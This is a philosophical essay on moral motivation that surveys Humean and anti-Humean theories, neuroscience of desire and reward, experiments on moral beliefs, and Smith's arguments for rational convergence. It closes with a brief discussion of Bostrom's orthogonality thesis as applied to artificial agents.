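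Moral beliefs, on the other hand, do not motivate by themselves. They usually accompany motivation because an intuition has caused both. The donor who watches a film about the famine may feel that it would be wrong to do nothing, and this feeling moves her and inclines her to form the belief. Radcliffe holds a similar view, on which a belief counts as a moral judgement only if it rests on the right sort of sentiment. Kauppinen thinks this is too strict, because people also form moral beliefs by reasoning from other beliefs or by taking somebody's word, and then the feeling may never come.

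Beliefs formed in these ways can still motivate people. Kauppinen agrees with Smith that someone who fully grasps moral concepts implicitly takes a moral belief to be about something that moves any rational person. But people can use a concept they only half grasp, as most of us use the word "water" without knowing any chemistry. Following Mark van Roojen, he argues that a person could therefore believe an act is right without seeing that this gives her a reason to do it. If she also has no desire to do right as such, and no moral intuitions, she can be perfectly rational and still be unmoved.

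Kauppinen's division between moral beliefs and intuitions accounts for several kinds of indifference without treating them as the same. A cynic may ignore his moral beliefs but unexpectedly have an intuition that moves him to do something kind. A psychopath may have the beliefs but be unable to have the intuitions, although Kauppinen suspects that a total absence of moral sentiment is rare even among psychopaths. VM patients also fit the division fairly well. Their beliefs seem to have survived, and if they have lost the feeling that accompanies the thought of smothering or pushing somebody, that might explain why they approve of it more readily.

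Kauppinen's claim about intuitions depends more on definition than his claim about beliefs does. A referee asked him whether it could seem to a psychopath that murder is worse than lying. Kauppinen answered that it could, but that this would be a "social intuition" about what other people would disapprove of. This applies Hare's inverted-commas reply to appearances. If an intuition without emotion isn't a moral intuition, then moral intuitions motivate partly because of how Kauppinen defines the term.

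The division does yield a testable prediction. If Kauppinen is right, people who come to believe that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong after seeing inside a slaughterhouse should, on average, feel more inclined to give up meat than people who are equally convinced by an argument. The gap should be smaller among people who strongly want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An externalist who accepts his account of belief would expect the same, since Kauppinen himself counts as an externalist about moral judgement. He disagrees with other externalists over whether there is a further kind of moral thought that no one can have without feeling some motivation.

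## Does motivation begin with desire? Evidence from neuroscience

When the famine donor rings her bank, a chain of events in her brain leads her thumb to press the keypad. The theories imply different chains, so tracing this one back might show whether her belief that she ought to give was enough to produce her wish to give, or whether a desire she already had was also necessary.

- *Humean.* A standing desire, perhaps to relieve suffering or to do right, combines with her new belief. Together they produce a desire to give, which leads to the payment.
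- *Anti-Humean, with a new desire.* Her belief produces the desire to give without help from a standing desire, and the new desire then leads to the payment. Nagel and Darwall think this can happen, and Smith's solution to the moral problem allows it.
- *Anti-Humean, with no separate desire.* Her beliefs lead to the payment, and her wanting to give is just her being moved by them, as Dancy holds.

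If researchers found a desire at work just before the payment, this would count against only Dancy's view, and even he could say that they had found the donor being moved by her beliefs. Many anti-Humeans already accept that a desire precedes normal action, so the question for neuroscience, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is whether a desire must also precede the moral belief. Finding a desire older than the belief would not be enough either, because the donor may have had a mild wish to do right for years that played no part this time.

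### Desire as reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) is the most developed attempt to find desire in the brain. The three faces are being motivated to get something, being pleased to get it, and treating it as a reward. Schroeder argues that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, and that motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire, though either can be absent. Someone who wants a committee to decide in her favour without her interfering has a desire that gives her nothing to do, and a depressed man may get what he wants and feel no pleasure.

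"Reward" here is a technical term from the study of learning. In reward learning, an animal adjusts its expectations and habits according to whether things turn out better or worse than it expected. Suppose a rat expects nothing from a lever, presses it, and gets a pellet worth 10. The reward prediction error, which is what it got minus what it expected, is 10. If its expectation rises by a fifth of the error each time, it will expect 2 on the next press and 3.6 on the one after, and the error will shrink from 10 to 8 to 6.4. Cells that release dopamine seem to signal this error. According to HCPLive's *Sex, Drugs and Video Games in Parkinson's Disease*, they fire more when a reward is better than expected, do not respond to a fully predicted one, and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

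On Schroeder's theory, the donor wants people in the famine to eat if her thought that they are eating contributes to a signal of this kind. News that the lorries have got through affects her learning much as the pellet affects the rat's.

This would help the Humean because the same dopamine cells also influence movement. Schroeder (2016), in *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology*, describes three influences that meet deep in the brain before a voluntary movement. One comes from neurons ready to trigger simple movements, another from many regions that seem to deal with perception and thought, and a third from the small group of dopamine cells. He reads these as what a person is ready to do, how things seem to her, and what she wants.

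### Parkinson's disease and Tourette syndrome

In Parkinson's disease, cells that release dopamine die. People with the disease struggle to start voluntary movements, and in severe cases they can hardly move, although their muscles still work and they may know what they ought to do. Schroeder takes this as evidence that thoughts do not ordinarily produce voluntary action unless the reward system contributes.

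The evidence is less direct than it looks. A woman who can't get out of her chair may still badly want to, so her desire seems to have survived the loss of movement. Apathy, or loss of motivation, is more relevant to the argument. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) reports that neural evidence links apathy in Parkinson's disease to systems crucial for goal-directed behaviour. Treatment can cause the opposite problem. *Impulse control disorders and dyskinesias in Parkinson's disease* (Voon, Napier and colleagues, 2017) reviews the association between dopamine drugs and impulse control disorders such as compulsive gambling. So dopamine probably affects how keenly people pursue things as well as whether they can move. But a man whose tablets make him gamble has not reasoned his way to a new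 desire, and we learn little from his case about how the donor acquired hers.

Tourette syndrome causes tics, which are sudden movements or sounds that a person makes without meaning to. Schroeder argues that tics and some habitual acts start in higher regions of the brain and bypass the reward system. So there may well be a route from thought to movement that doesn't involve desire, but it produces acts like an involuntary shout, or a driver turning towards his office out of habit on a Saturday. If moral beliefs moved people by this route, the donor's payment would resemble a tic.

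That is a good objection to the view that moral beliefs bypass the reward system, but it has no force against Nagel, because a belief that produces a new desire can motivate through the reward system as any other motive does.

### Wanting, liking and judging best

Kent Berridge concludes from experiments on rats that "liking" (the pleasure of a reward) and "wanting" (the pull towards it) depend on partly separate systems, and that dopamine matters mainly for wanting. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as babies do, and Berridge uses this reaction as a sign that they like it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant regions will starve beside a full bowl of food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

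His "wanting" is narrower than desire as philosophers use the word. It is a pull set off by cues such as the smell of a bakery. An addict can feel it towards a drug he no longer enjoys and wishes he had never tried. The donor's calm wish to set up a monthly payment may involve very little of it.

Philosophers also disagree about the dopamine system's psychological role. Schroeder reports that Carolyn Morillo identified its activity with pleasure and that Gideon Yaffe reads it as a judgement about what it would be best to do, while he himself takes it to express changes in how well a person's intrinsic desires seem to be satisfied. Berridge's rats are a problem for Morillo's view, and the addict is a problem for Yaffe's, which seems to imply that the man judges taking the drug best. Neuroscientists disagree too. In Scientific American's *Dopamine*, some researchers hold that dopamine signals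 desire, others that it helps to predict rewards, and others take a position in between.

Schroeder thinks that a detailed map of causal connections in the brain could help decide between these readings. If judgements about what is good directly activated the dopamine system and sweet tastes did not, that would favour Yaffe. If sweet tastes, massage and the relief of thirst were by far the main things that activated it, that would be some evidence for Morillo.

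He applies the same method to a man called Farhad, who thinks it best to raise his hand in a strike vote, and does so. Some philosophers say that this thought alone explains the vote, while others add a standing desire to do what is best. Schroeder argues that both views imply claims about Farhad's brain. If a desire disposes people to feel pleasure when they get what they want, and influences action as hunger and thirst do, then anyone who says that Farhad acted without a standing desire must hold that no separate brain structure with those features helped cause his vote.

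A philosopher might try to avoid refutation by counting any such structure as part of Farhad's *thought*. Schroeder answers that the thought would then have the features she had said belong to desires and not to thoughts. This seems right, but pleasure and a hunger-like influence on action are marks of desires in general, old or new. A desire to raise his hand that Farhad's thought had produced only half a second earlier could have both. So the map would have to show that the structure was already playing this role before he formed his opinion, and that the vote depended on it.

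### Four theories of moral motivation

In 2010, Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols compared four deliberately simplified theories of the kind of moral motivation that deserves credit.

- *Instrumentalist.* People act well because they believe that an act would serve something they already want.
- *Cognitivist.* A judgement that an act is right motivates people without help from an earlier desire. (This is an anti-Humean view, and goes well beyond the claim that moral judgements are beliefs.)
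- *Sentimentalist.* Emotions such as compassion move people to act well.
- *Personalist.* Good character moves them, which includes moral understanding, lasting desires, emotional tendencies and habits.

They concluded that the science did not single out one theory but did raise serious problems for several popular ones. The theories that fitted best owed more to Hume or Aristotle than to Kant. Instrumentalism draws support from evidence that the reward system, which seems necessary for normal action, also realises people's basic desires. Personalism, the Aristotelian theory, can use the same evidence and can also accommodate a person who does the right thing partly from habit. Sentimentalists can point to the close connections between emotion and reward, but they need to explain how someone can do her duty while feeling only boredom.

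The cognitivist theory, which is the most Kantian, did worst in the comparison, and the evidence from tics and from patients with frontal damage counts against it. But a Kantian can say, as Nagel can, that the judgement motivates through the reward system. The comparison therefore counts heavily only against the version in which judgement motivates without that system, and few anti-Humeans need that version.

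### May's experiments on bad behaviour

Joshua May defends the version that survives, on which moral beliefs can give people new desires. He argued for it in a 2018 book, which he summarises in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May, 2019). He imagines a friend who comes back from a meditation retreat convinced that he is a bit of a jerk because he boasts and never asks about anyone else's problems. This conviction makes the friend want to change. A Humean will say the friend must already have wanted to be a good person, but May sees no empirical reason why this must always be so.

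May also denies that only desires involve the reward system. The belief that second-hand smoke causes cancer is neutral, but the belief that smoking near children is *wrong* represents it as bad, as an aversion does. He suggests that moral beliefs can therefore have some of the effects that Schroeder and Sinhababu attribute to desires. But a person can represent something as bad without responding to it as bad. A chess player, for example, can see that a move is bad for her opponent and be delighted. May has to show that moral beliefs produce the response without a desire.

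His evidence that moral beliefs motivate people comes mostly from studies of temptation. In experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants could toss a coin to decide whether they or someone else would get a benefit. Among those who tossed it, the result favoured the tosser around 90 per cent of the time, so many of them must have fiddled it. Yet the fiddlers rated what they had done as moral, unlike participants who hadn't bothered with the coin. Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong found that people were a little less honest and generous after supporting environmentally friendly products, as if they had earned some leeway. And when people could lie about how many puzzles they had solved, most exaggerated by only about 10 per cent, and cheated less if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments. (The last result is doubtful, since a large replication in 2018 by Bruno Verschuere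 and colleagues did not find it.)

May argues that people who cared only about themselves would keep the money and not bother with the coin. This is a reasonable case against egoism, but it doesn't refute the Humean, who can say that the participants wanted the money and also wanted to do right. May himself attributes to people an intrinsic concern to do what is right as such, which he calls "moral integrity", and this is the standing desire that a Humean needs.

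May grants most of this. In *Joshua May's Reply* (2018), a message published on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, he agrees that the empirical research is "unfortunately not very useful for settling that debate". He says he is largely on the defensive in that part of the book, arguing only that the science gives nobody a reason to be a Humean.

### Do beliefs or emotions predict what people do?

In *Do moral beliefs motivate action?*, Díaz tried to make further progress by measuring moral beliefs and moral emotions separately. Participants rated pairs of statements such as "I believe that we should avoid unfairness first and foremost" and "I feel guilty when I am unfair in my actions". Díaz then tested which ratings better predicted behaviour, holding the other ratings constant.

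| Study | Participants | Behaviour | What predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 170 | Reported efforts to avoid spreading COVID-19 | Emotions |
| Low stakes | 298 | Giving away tickets in a £10 raffle | Beliefs |
| High stakes | 294 | Giving away tickets in a £300 raffle | Emotions |

In the £10 raffle, people gave away about 0.6 more of their ten tickets for each extra point on the six-point belief scale. In the £300 raffle, people gave away about 1.1 more for each extra point on the emotion scale, and beliefs made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that when much is at stake, emotions explain the apparent influence of moral beliefs, which supports the Humean view. To explain the £10 result, he suggests that people who cared little about the raffle acted on the beliefs they had just reported so as not to feel inconsistent, or that moral beliefs do motivate, but so weakly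 that almost any competing motive outweighs them.

Another possibility, which the analysis can't exclude, is that believing unfairness is wrong makes people feel guilty about it, and the guilt makes them share. Beliefs would then be the source of the motivation, as Nagel thinks, but their influence would disappear once the analysis held guilt constant. A study of whether rain causes accidents would go wrong in the same way if it compared only roads that were equally wet. Díaz checked that beliefs and emotions did not vary together so closely that the analysis broke down, which shows that the two are distinguishable, but one could still cause the other. The studies also measured emotions instead of desires, and because they measured everything only once, they can't show which came first.

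### An experiment that could separate the two views

A better test would start before anyone changed her mind. Researchers could first measure how much participants care about farm animals and about doing right, using their choices, their feelings and the response of their reward systems to unexpected news. They could then give a randomly chosen half a purely verbal argument that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, with no upsetting film, and give the rest an argument about something else. Afterwards, they would repeat the measurements. Among the people whom the argument persuaded, let S be the strength of the relevant desires beforehand and D the increase in their desire to avoid such meat. In the simplest case:

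D = a + bS

If every new desire depends on an old one, *a* should be zero, because people with no relevant desire would not gain one from their new belief. If moral beliefs can produce desires by themselves, *a* should be greater than zero. Both sides can accept that *b* is positive, since May agrees that new desires sometimes come from standing ones.

The studies of coin tosses, green products and cheating do not have this design, because they did not change people's moral beliefs and track their desires before and after the change. The classroom studies of meat-eating did change some students' opinions but, as Díaz notes, did not measure their desires.

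Even this experiment might not convince everyone. Most people care at least a little about doing right, so researchers would have few participants near S = 0 and would have to estimate *a* from people who cared more. Psychopaths might provide data near S = 0, if enough of them found the argument persuasive. A Humean could also attribute a positive *a* to a desire too faint for the tests to detect, though this would be less plausible if *a* were large. And Sinhababu could accept that the belief had caused the desire but deny that the participant had *reasoned* her way to it. The researchers would then also have to show that the desire depended on her seeing the point of the argument, for instance by checking whether the desire faded when she found a flaw in a premise.

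## Would every rational agent, human or artificial, be moved by morality?

An experiment on meat-eaters could show at most how moral beliefs affect human beings, but Smith's solution to the moral problem commits him to a claim about all possible rational agents. The donor's belief that she would want herself to give if she were fully rational could move her even if it were false. But if all such beliefs are false, nobody has any moral obligations. Smith accepts this. He closed *The Moral Problem* by suggesting that philosophers could assume that fully rational people would want the same things, and look for arguments to show it. If there are no such arguments, Mackie's error theory is correct.

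### Why agreement among actual people is not enough

Two people can be well informed and have coherent, unified desires without wanting the same things. A man may want above all for wild places to stay wild, while his sister wants as many people as possible to have homes. If what is right depended on what each would want after full reflection, building houses on a marsh might be right relative to her and wrong relative to him. To exclude this relativism, Smith added a convergence requirement in 1994, under which an intrinsic desire counts only if everyone whose desires were beyond rational criticism would share it.

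Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons were among the early critics of the requirement, in 1996. One question in the debate was whom "everyone" includes. In his 2024 reassessment, Smith explains why it cannot include only people who actually exist. If all actual people wanted only one thing for its own sake, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree, but only because they happened to share that desire. If they had all wanted glory instead, the moral facts would have been different, so morality would be relative to the desires of a whole population instead of one person's. To rule this out, every *possible* being whose desires were beyond criticism would have to agree.

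To show what he thinks is at stake, Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, describes a man who tortures a baby for fun. The man knows exactly what he is doing, and fun is the only thing he wants for its own sake. His desire does not depend on a false belief, so on Hume's view it is not open to rational criticism. He might even be open to such criticism if he *refrained*, because he would be passing up an effective means to his only end. Smith concludes that unless we are prepared to be sceptics about morality, we need an argument that the man's desire is itself contrary to reason, and the horror nearly everyone else would feel does not provide one.

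### The Daleks

Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, doubts that any such argument exists. His example is the Daleks, aliens from the BBC series *Doctor Who* who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. They are superb logicians and chess players, and they plan their massacres with great foresight. It is hard to say what mistake in reasoning they make.

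If a rationalist understands rationality narrowly, as little more than consistency, the Daleks are rational and he has no argument that would move them. If he understands it more broadly, so that a rational being must see the point of not exterminating people, he has put morality into his definition of rationality, and the claim that rational beings are moral becomes much less interesting. On that definition, perhaps only people lucky enough to be well brought up would count as rational.

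Smith worried that without convergence our concern for justice would be arbitrary. We would have it because of our upbringing, as someone might love the town she grew up in, and we could not seriously disapprove of people who lacked it. Lenman replies that people take many things seriously that reason does not require. Romeo would not care if somebody proved that reason does not require him to love Juliet. Moral concern can also be contingent without being a mere taste. A woman need not mind if a medicine would make her lose her liking for Coca-Cola, but she will mind a great deal if it would make her willing to betray her friends, because she disapproves of betrayal even by a future self who sees nothing wrong with it.

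Smith allows that some reasons depend on tastes. Someone who prefers beer to wine has a reason to buy beer, and fully rational people could agree on this because they would all want themselves to buy beer if they had that preference. But he thinks they would not all want themselves to collect scalps if they thought scalp-hunting noble. Lenman agrees about the scalps but explains the difference in another way. On his account, Iago's hatred of Othello gives him a reason to plot against Othello. We refuse to endorse the plot because we object morally to the hatred, and we need not suppose that the hatred is irrational.

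Smith also argued from disagreement. If the donor says that giving is right and her brother says that it isn't, at least one of them has a false belief. A false belief is a fault from the point of view of reason, so we expect fully rational people to agree about what is right. Lenman thinks this argument is too quick. On an undemanding view of truth, such as Crispin Wright's, a claim can be true or false if it has the grammar of an assertion and people follow some standards in making it. A claim that is false in this sense need not contain an error that reasoning would expose. On a more demanding view, a false claim might contain such an error, but then disagreement alone does not show that either person has said anything true or false. For example, trustees of a gallery can disagree about whether to buy a Turner or a Pollock, and Smith himself does not expect reason to settle such questions.

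Finally, Lenman considers how people would react to learning whether all rational beings would converge on the same desires. If philosophers proved that rational beings need not share any desires, he thinks we would still punish murderers and prefer just governments to unjust ones. Simon Blackburn used the word "shmoralizing" for what people would do if they gave up the mistaken part of moral thought and kept the rest, and he suspected that it would look exactly like moralizing. If rational beings did converge, but on what the Daleks want, Lenman thinks we would lose interest in what reason requires. He takes this as grounds for doubting that we are very interested in it now.

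This is more persuasive about what people care about than about what moral judgements mean. A family that has lost its faith may still sing carols every Christmas, but it does not follow that the carols were never about God. Similarly, people might go on condemning murder after discovering that their condemnation had presupposed something false. In his reply, *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999), Smith argues that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and that the anti-rationalism behind them is implausible. But even if Smith is right about what moral judgements mean, he still needs an argument that rational beings would converge, and the Daleks make it hard to see what that argument could be.

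### Why the 1994 argument for convergence failed

Smith's original argument relied on the link between what people believe to be desirable and what they want. People who argue about ethics adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit, a state philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". If people are coherent, their desires change along with their beliefs about what is desirable. Smith thought that as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking, they would gradually give up claims that these arguments did not support. At the limit, ideal reasoners would have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so the same intrinsic desires.

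Smith thought moral rationalism supported this prediction. On his view, morality makes it possible for people to get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and moral facts that even ideal reasoners could not discover would not make this possible. So *if* there are moral facts, ideal reasoners will know them and agree. The trouble is that Smith also wanted to use their agreement to show that there are moral facts.

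In 1994, Smith had to explain, without assuming what people would agree on, why reflective equilibrium would lead them to agree. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath showed in 2010 why this is difficult. As he presents their objection, the conclusions people reach through reflective equilibrium are only as credible as the judgements they start from. A man who is certain that foreigners' suffering doesn't matter can make all his other opinions cohere with that one, but the result will be no more credible than the judgement he started from.

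Smith now accepts the objection and illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, both excellent, called Shinger and Shcanlon after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Shinger may want one man's arm broken if that would spare a very large number of strangers a headache each, while Shcanlon will not.

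On Smith's analysis, the desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would all want, so we can't identify ideal reasoners as those whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. In 1994, he tried to exclude bad starting points by accusing the people who held them of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says he could not explain what either fault was without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share. He calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure".

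If the rest of the book is correct, this failure is serious, because moral judgements presuppose that every possible ideal reasoner shares certain desires, and we have no good reason to think that they do. Smith says it is no surprise that some philosophers conclude that there are no moral facts, and cites Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001). That conclusion does not strictly follow, since rational beings might converge even if no one has proved that they would. But Shinger and Shcanlon are evidence that they would diverge, because both seem to meet every standard of coherence on Smith's list.

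### Reasons from the nature of agency

Smith's replacement argument starts from what it is to be an agent and is meant to avoid moral assumptions. Philosophers call such theories "constitutivist" because they derive reasons from what constitutes agency. The argument in Smith's 2024 paper, slightly simplified, has six steps.

1. *Agents can be better or worse as agents.* A parasite gets its nourishment at the expense of a host, and we can rank parasites by how well they do so without approving of any of them. An agent forms beliefs about means and acts on them to satisfy its intrinsic desires, and we can rank agents by how well they do that. Kangaroos and great white sharks are agents in this sense, though they come low in the ranking.
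2. *The best agents respond to reasons robustly.* An ideal agent does what she has reason to do in her actual circumstances and would also do so in any others she might face. She never gets it right by a fluke.
3. *We can compare theories of reasons by looking at their ideal agents.* If two theories explain equally much and are equally simple, the better one is the one whose ideal agents do what they have reason to do more robustly.
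4. *Ideal agents are fragile on a Humean theory of reasons.* Changes in their own desires, or interference by other agents, can easily stop them from doing what they have reason to do.
5. *Two intrinsic desires would make them more robust.* One is that all agents have the capacities to realise their desires and to learn how. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that use would itself interfere with someone.
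6. *So an agent who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism.* Everyone who is capable of having reasons therefore has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else she wants.

Smith thinks we can know by reflection alone that we are agents. Someone who wonders whether she can learn anything just by thinking wants to find out, and believes that thinking about the question will help. When she thinks about it, she acts on this desire and belief. If she concludes, as Descartes did, that she exists, she has satisfied her desire and shown that she is an agent.

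The fourth step concerns a Humean theory of *normative* reasons, not of motivation. On this theory, the donor's reasons depend entirely on what she would want if her present desires were unified and she knew how to satisfy them. A Humean can add that an ideal agent has the self-control to do what she thinks best when tempted. But self-control does not remove every threat. A woman may want adventure so much at twenty that she wrecks her health and at forty can do nothing she then wants to do, even if her desires at twenty were coherent. Other people can also get in her way, and on the Humean theory she will avoid conflict with them only if their desires happen to harmonise with hers, she can dominate them, or they cannot reach her.

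Under Smith's theory, an ideal agent wants to leave her future self and other people free to act, and she lives among other ideal agents who want the same. If one of them lost the desire not to interfere, she would still have a reason not to interfere, and she could use self-control to act on it. On the Humean theory, someone without the desire might have no such reason, in which case self-control could not help.

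This convergence is more limited than the one Smith defended in 1994. Ideal agents share the desires to help and not to interfere, but otherwise they may want very different things. Smith no longer sees this as a problem, because it leaves people free to choose how to live. He counts as moral only the reasons that do not depend on what a person happens to want. A Dalek clever enough to have reasons at all therefore has a reason not to exterminate anyone, and it is defective as an agent because it has no desire to refrain.

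The comparison in the third step can mislead, because a theory could make its ideal agents very robust by requiring little of them. If people had reason only to keep breathing, they would nearly always do what they had reason to do. Smith can reply that such a theory explains too little. He claims here only that his theory is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is better than all others for another occasion.

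### Does a good agent have reason to be one?

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) attacked earlier versions of the argument. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman answers several of Bukoski's objections on Smith's behalf, though she is not convinced that his project succeeds. One objection she discusses is that "ideal agent" has two meanings. In *The Moral Problem*, the ideal self whose wishes determine the donor's reasons is *fully rational*, while in the argument from agency, the ideal agent is an *excellent example of her kind*, which may not be the same thing. For example, an excellent tapeworm drains its host very efficiently, but a tapeworm that could think might ask why it should want to be excellent.

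David Enoch has raised a related question about all theories of this sort. If agents are subject to certain standards just by being agents, why care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very similar but not subject to those standards? Lindeman replies that Smith only has to show that the nature of agency explains why people all have certain reasons, not that they must care about agency.

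To connect the two meanings, she points out that full rationality includes being well informed, because someone who wants the right thing despite her ignorance is merely lucky. An agent with no desire to protect her own powers of reasoning also depends on luck, because she might ruin them for some pleasure and then be unable to tell what is desirable. So a fully rational self would have any desire that a good agent needs in order to keep reasoning well. This seems to justify a desire to look after one's own mind, which would be enough to connect the two ideals at that point, but it doesn't yet justify a desire to look after anyone else's.

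*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism with clearer terminology, and so is not a new approach. That need not make constitutivism false. Lenman had made a similar prediction, that a rationalist who enriched his notion of rationality might find that his ambitious Kantian claim had become a modest Aristotelian one.

Bukoski also asks why a good agent should preserve her capacities at all, since a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system has to last until the missile reaches its target, and that agents never reach theirs. Telling a joke is complete at the punch line, but spending time with friends has no such point of completion. She thinks that realising intrinsic desires, such as caring for one's family, is usually like spending time with friends. But some intrinsic desires can be fully realised.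 If a woman wants only to see her brother's murderer hanged, then after the hanging she no longer needs her capacities, like a missile that has reached its target. Lindeman could say that an agent's function is to realise whatever desires she has or may come to have, which fits Smith's remark that the function does not depend on the content of those desires.

### From one's own capacities to everyone's

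Even if a good agent protects her own capacities, Smith has to explain why she should want to protect other people's for their own sake. Lindeman reports that Bukoski thinks Smith assumes a person's relationship to other people is relevantly like her relationship to her future self. But her future self is the same person she is, and if Smith simply declares that this difference doesn't matter, he assumes the impartiality he set out to derive.

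Lindeman thinks that Smith can rely on two narrower similarities. The donor can directly exercise only her present capacities, but she can affect both her own future capacities and other people's, and she depends on both. What she can do next year depends on how she treats herself now, and also on her doctor and the people who run the water supply. She can therefore damage her future agency indirectly by harming someone she will later depend on, and in principle this could be anyone. A merely selfish agent could try to protect only the people she expects to need, but she cannot foresee whom she will need. Lindeman concludes that an agent who cares about everyone is better prepared, and so closer to ideal.

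This does not seem to justify an *intrinsic* desire to help. Uncertainty about the future is a reason to take precautions, but a person can take them from entirely selfish motives. The argument also covers only the possibilities in which other people are useful. The donor might one day depend on any given stranger, but he might also rob her, and helping him become a more capable agent would make him better at robbing her. Lindeman raises this difficulty in a note and suggests that Smith might require an agent to protect her future capacities only as far as possible. But if every possibility counts, however remote, it is unclear why an agent who wants to stay ideal should help everyone instead of eliminating them, as a Dalek would, so that nobody can interfere.

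The 2024 version of Smith's argument avoids part of this objection because it compares whole theories of reasons rather than the policies of individuals. The donor's agency is protected by *other people's* desire not to interfere with her. If this desire is part of being a good agent, everyone in the ideal world has it. If a theory required each agent to care only about her own capacities, the donor would lack this protection. So Smith is probably right that agents as a group would do what they have reason to do more reliably if his theory were true and they lived up to it.

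But Smith began with a standard for ranking individual agents. A parasite does better if other parasites leave its host alone, but it does not become a better parasite by leaving their hosts alone. In the same way, the donor's agency is more secure if her neighbours do not interfere with her, but that does not show that she is a better agent if she does not interfere with them. Smith needs a reason to count non-interference as a merit in each agent when it mainly benefits the others. He builds it into the ideal by requiring ideal agents to live among other ideal agents, but a Humean can reasonably ask why being a good agent should depend on who else is around, and until that is answered, the argument lacks its most important step.

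### How much would the argument settle?

If the argument works, people have reasons to help others, to avoid interfering with them, and otherwise to do what they want. Smith concedes that the content and weight of these reasons are very vague, which he connects with Bukoski's critique. Hunger stops people from pursuing almost anything else, so the donor has a reason to give to famine relief. But the argument doesn't establish whether that reason outweighs her reason to buy a boiler. It also leaves unclear whom she should help, since Smith counts sharks, and perhaps some insects, as agents.

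This vagueness doesn't worry Smith, who thinks people can agree on social rules that make the reasons more definite. Philosophers can also return to seeking reflective equilibrium, starting from the reasons the argument has established rather than from their firmest moral convictions. This reduces the risk of starting from bad premises, but Shinger may still give so much weight to helping the strangers with headaches that he wants to break the man's arm, and Shcanlon may still refuse. Smith expects reflection to leave a good deal for social rules to settle. Different societies could choose different rules, so some of the contingency that troubled him in 1994 would remain, though only within limits that hold for everyone.

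### Artificial agents

Nick Bostrom applied part of this dispute to machines in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about calculating the digits of pi. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning.

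The Humean theory of motivation supports Bostrom's view, but he denied that his view depended on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its makers might build it so differently from a human being that nothing in it clearly corresponded to a belief or a desire. He also allowed that moral facts might move any fully *rational* agent, because a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack some other part of rationality.

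Smith can therefore agree with Bostrom that such a machine could exist. His own claim is about how to assess such minds. He would say that if the machine is an agent capable of having reasons, it has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, and that it is defective if it does not want to.

The theories of moral motivation differ on what a machine would need in order to be moved by morality. If Sinhababu is right, its makers would have to give it a suitable intrinsic desire, or some process other than reasoning that would produce one. On McDowell's view, it would need a virtuous person's full understanding of particular situations, which no set of rules could capture. On Smith's current view, a machine would have moral reasons if it had the capacities of agency and understood what it is to be open to criticism. But it might not want to act on those reasons, because an agent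 can fall far short of Smith's ideal and still be very good at getting what it wants.
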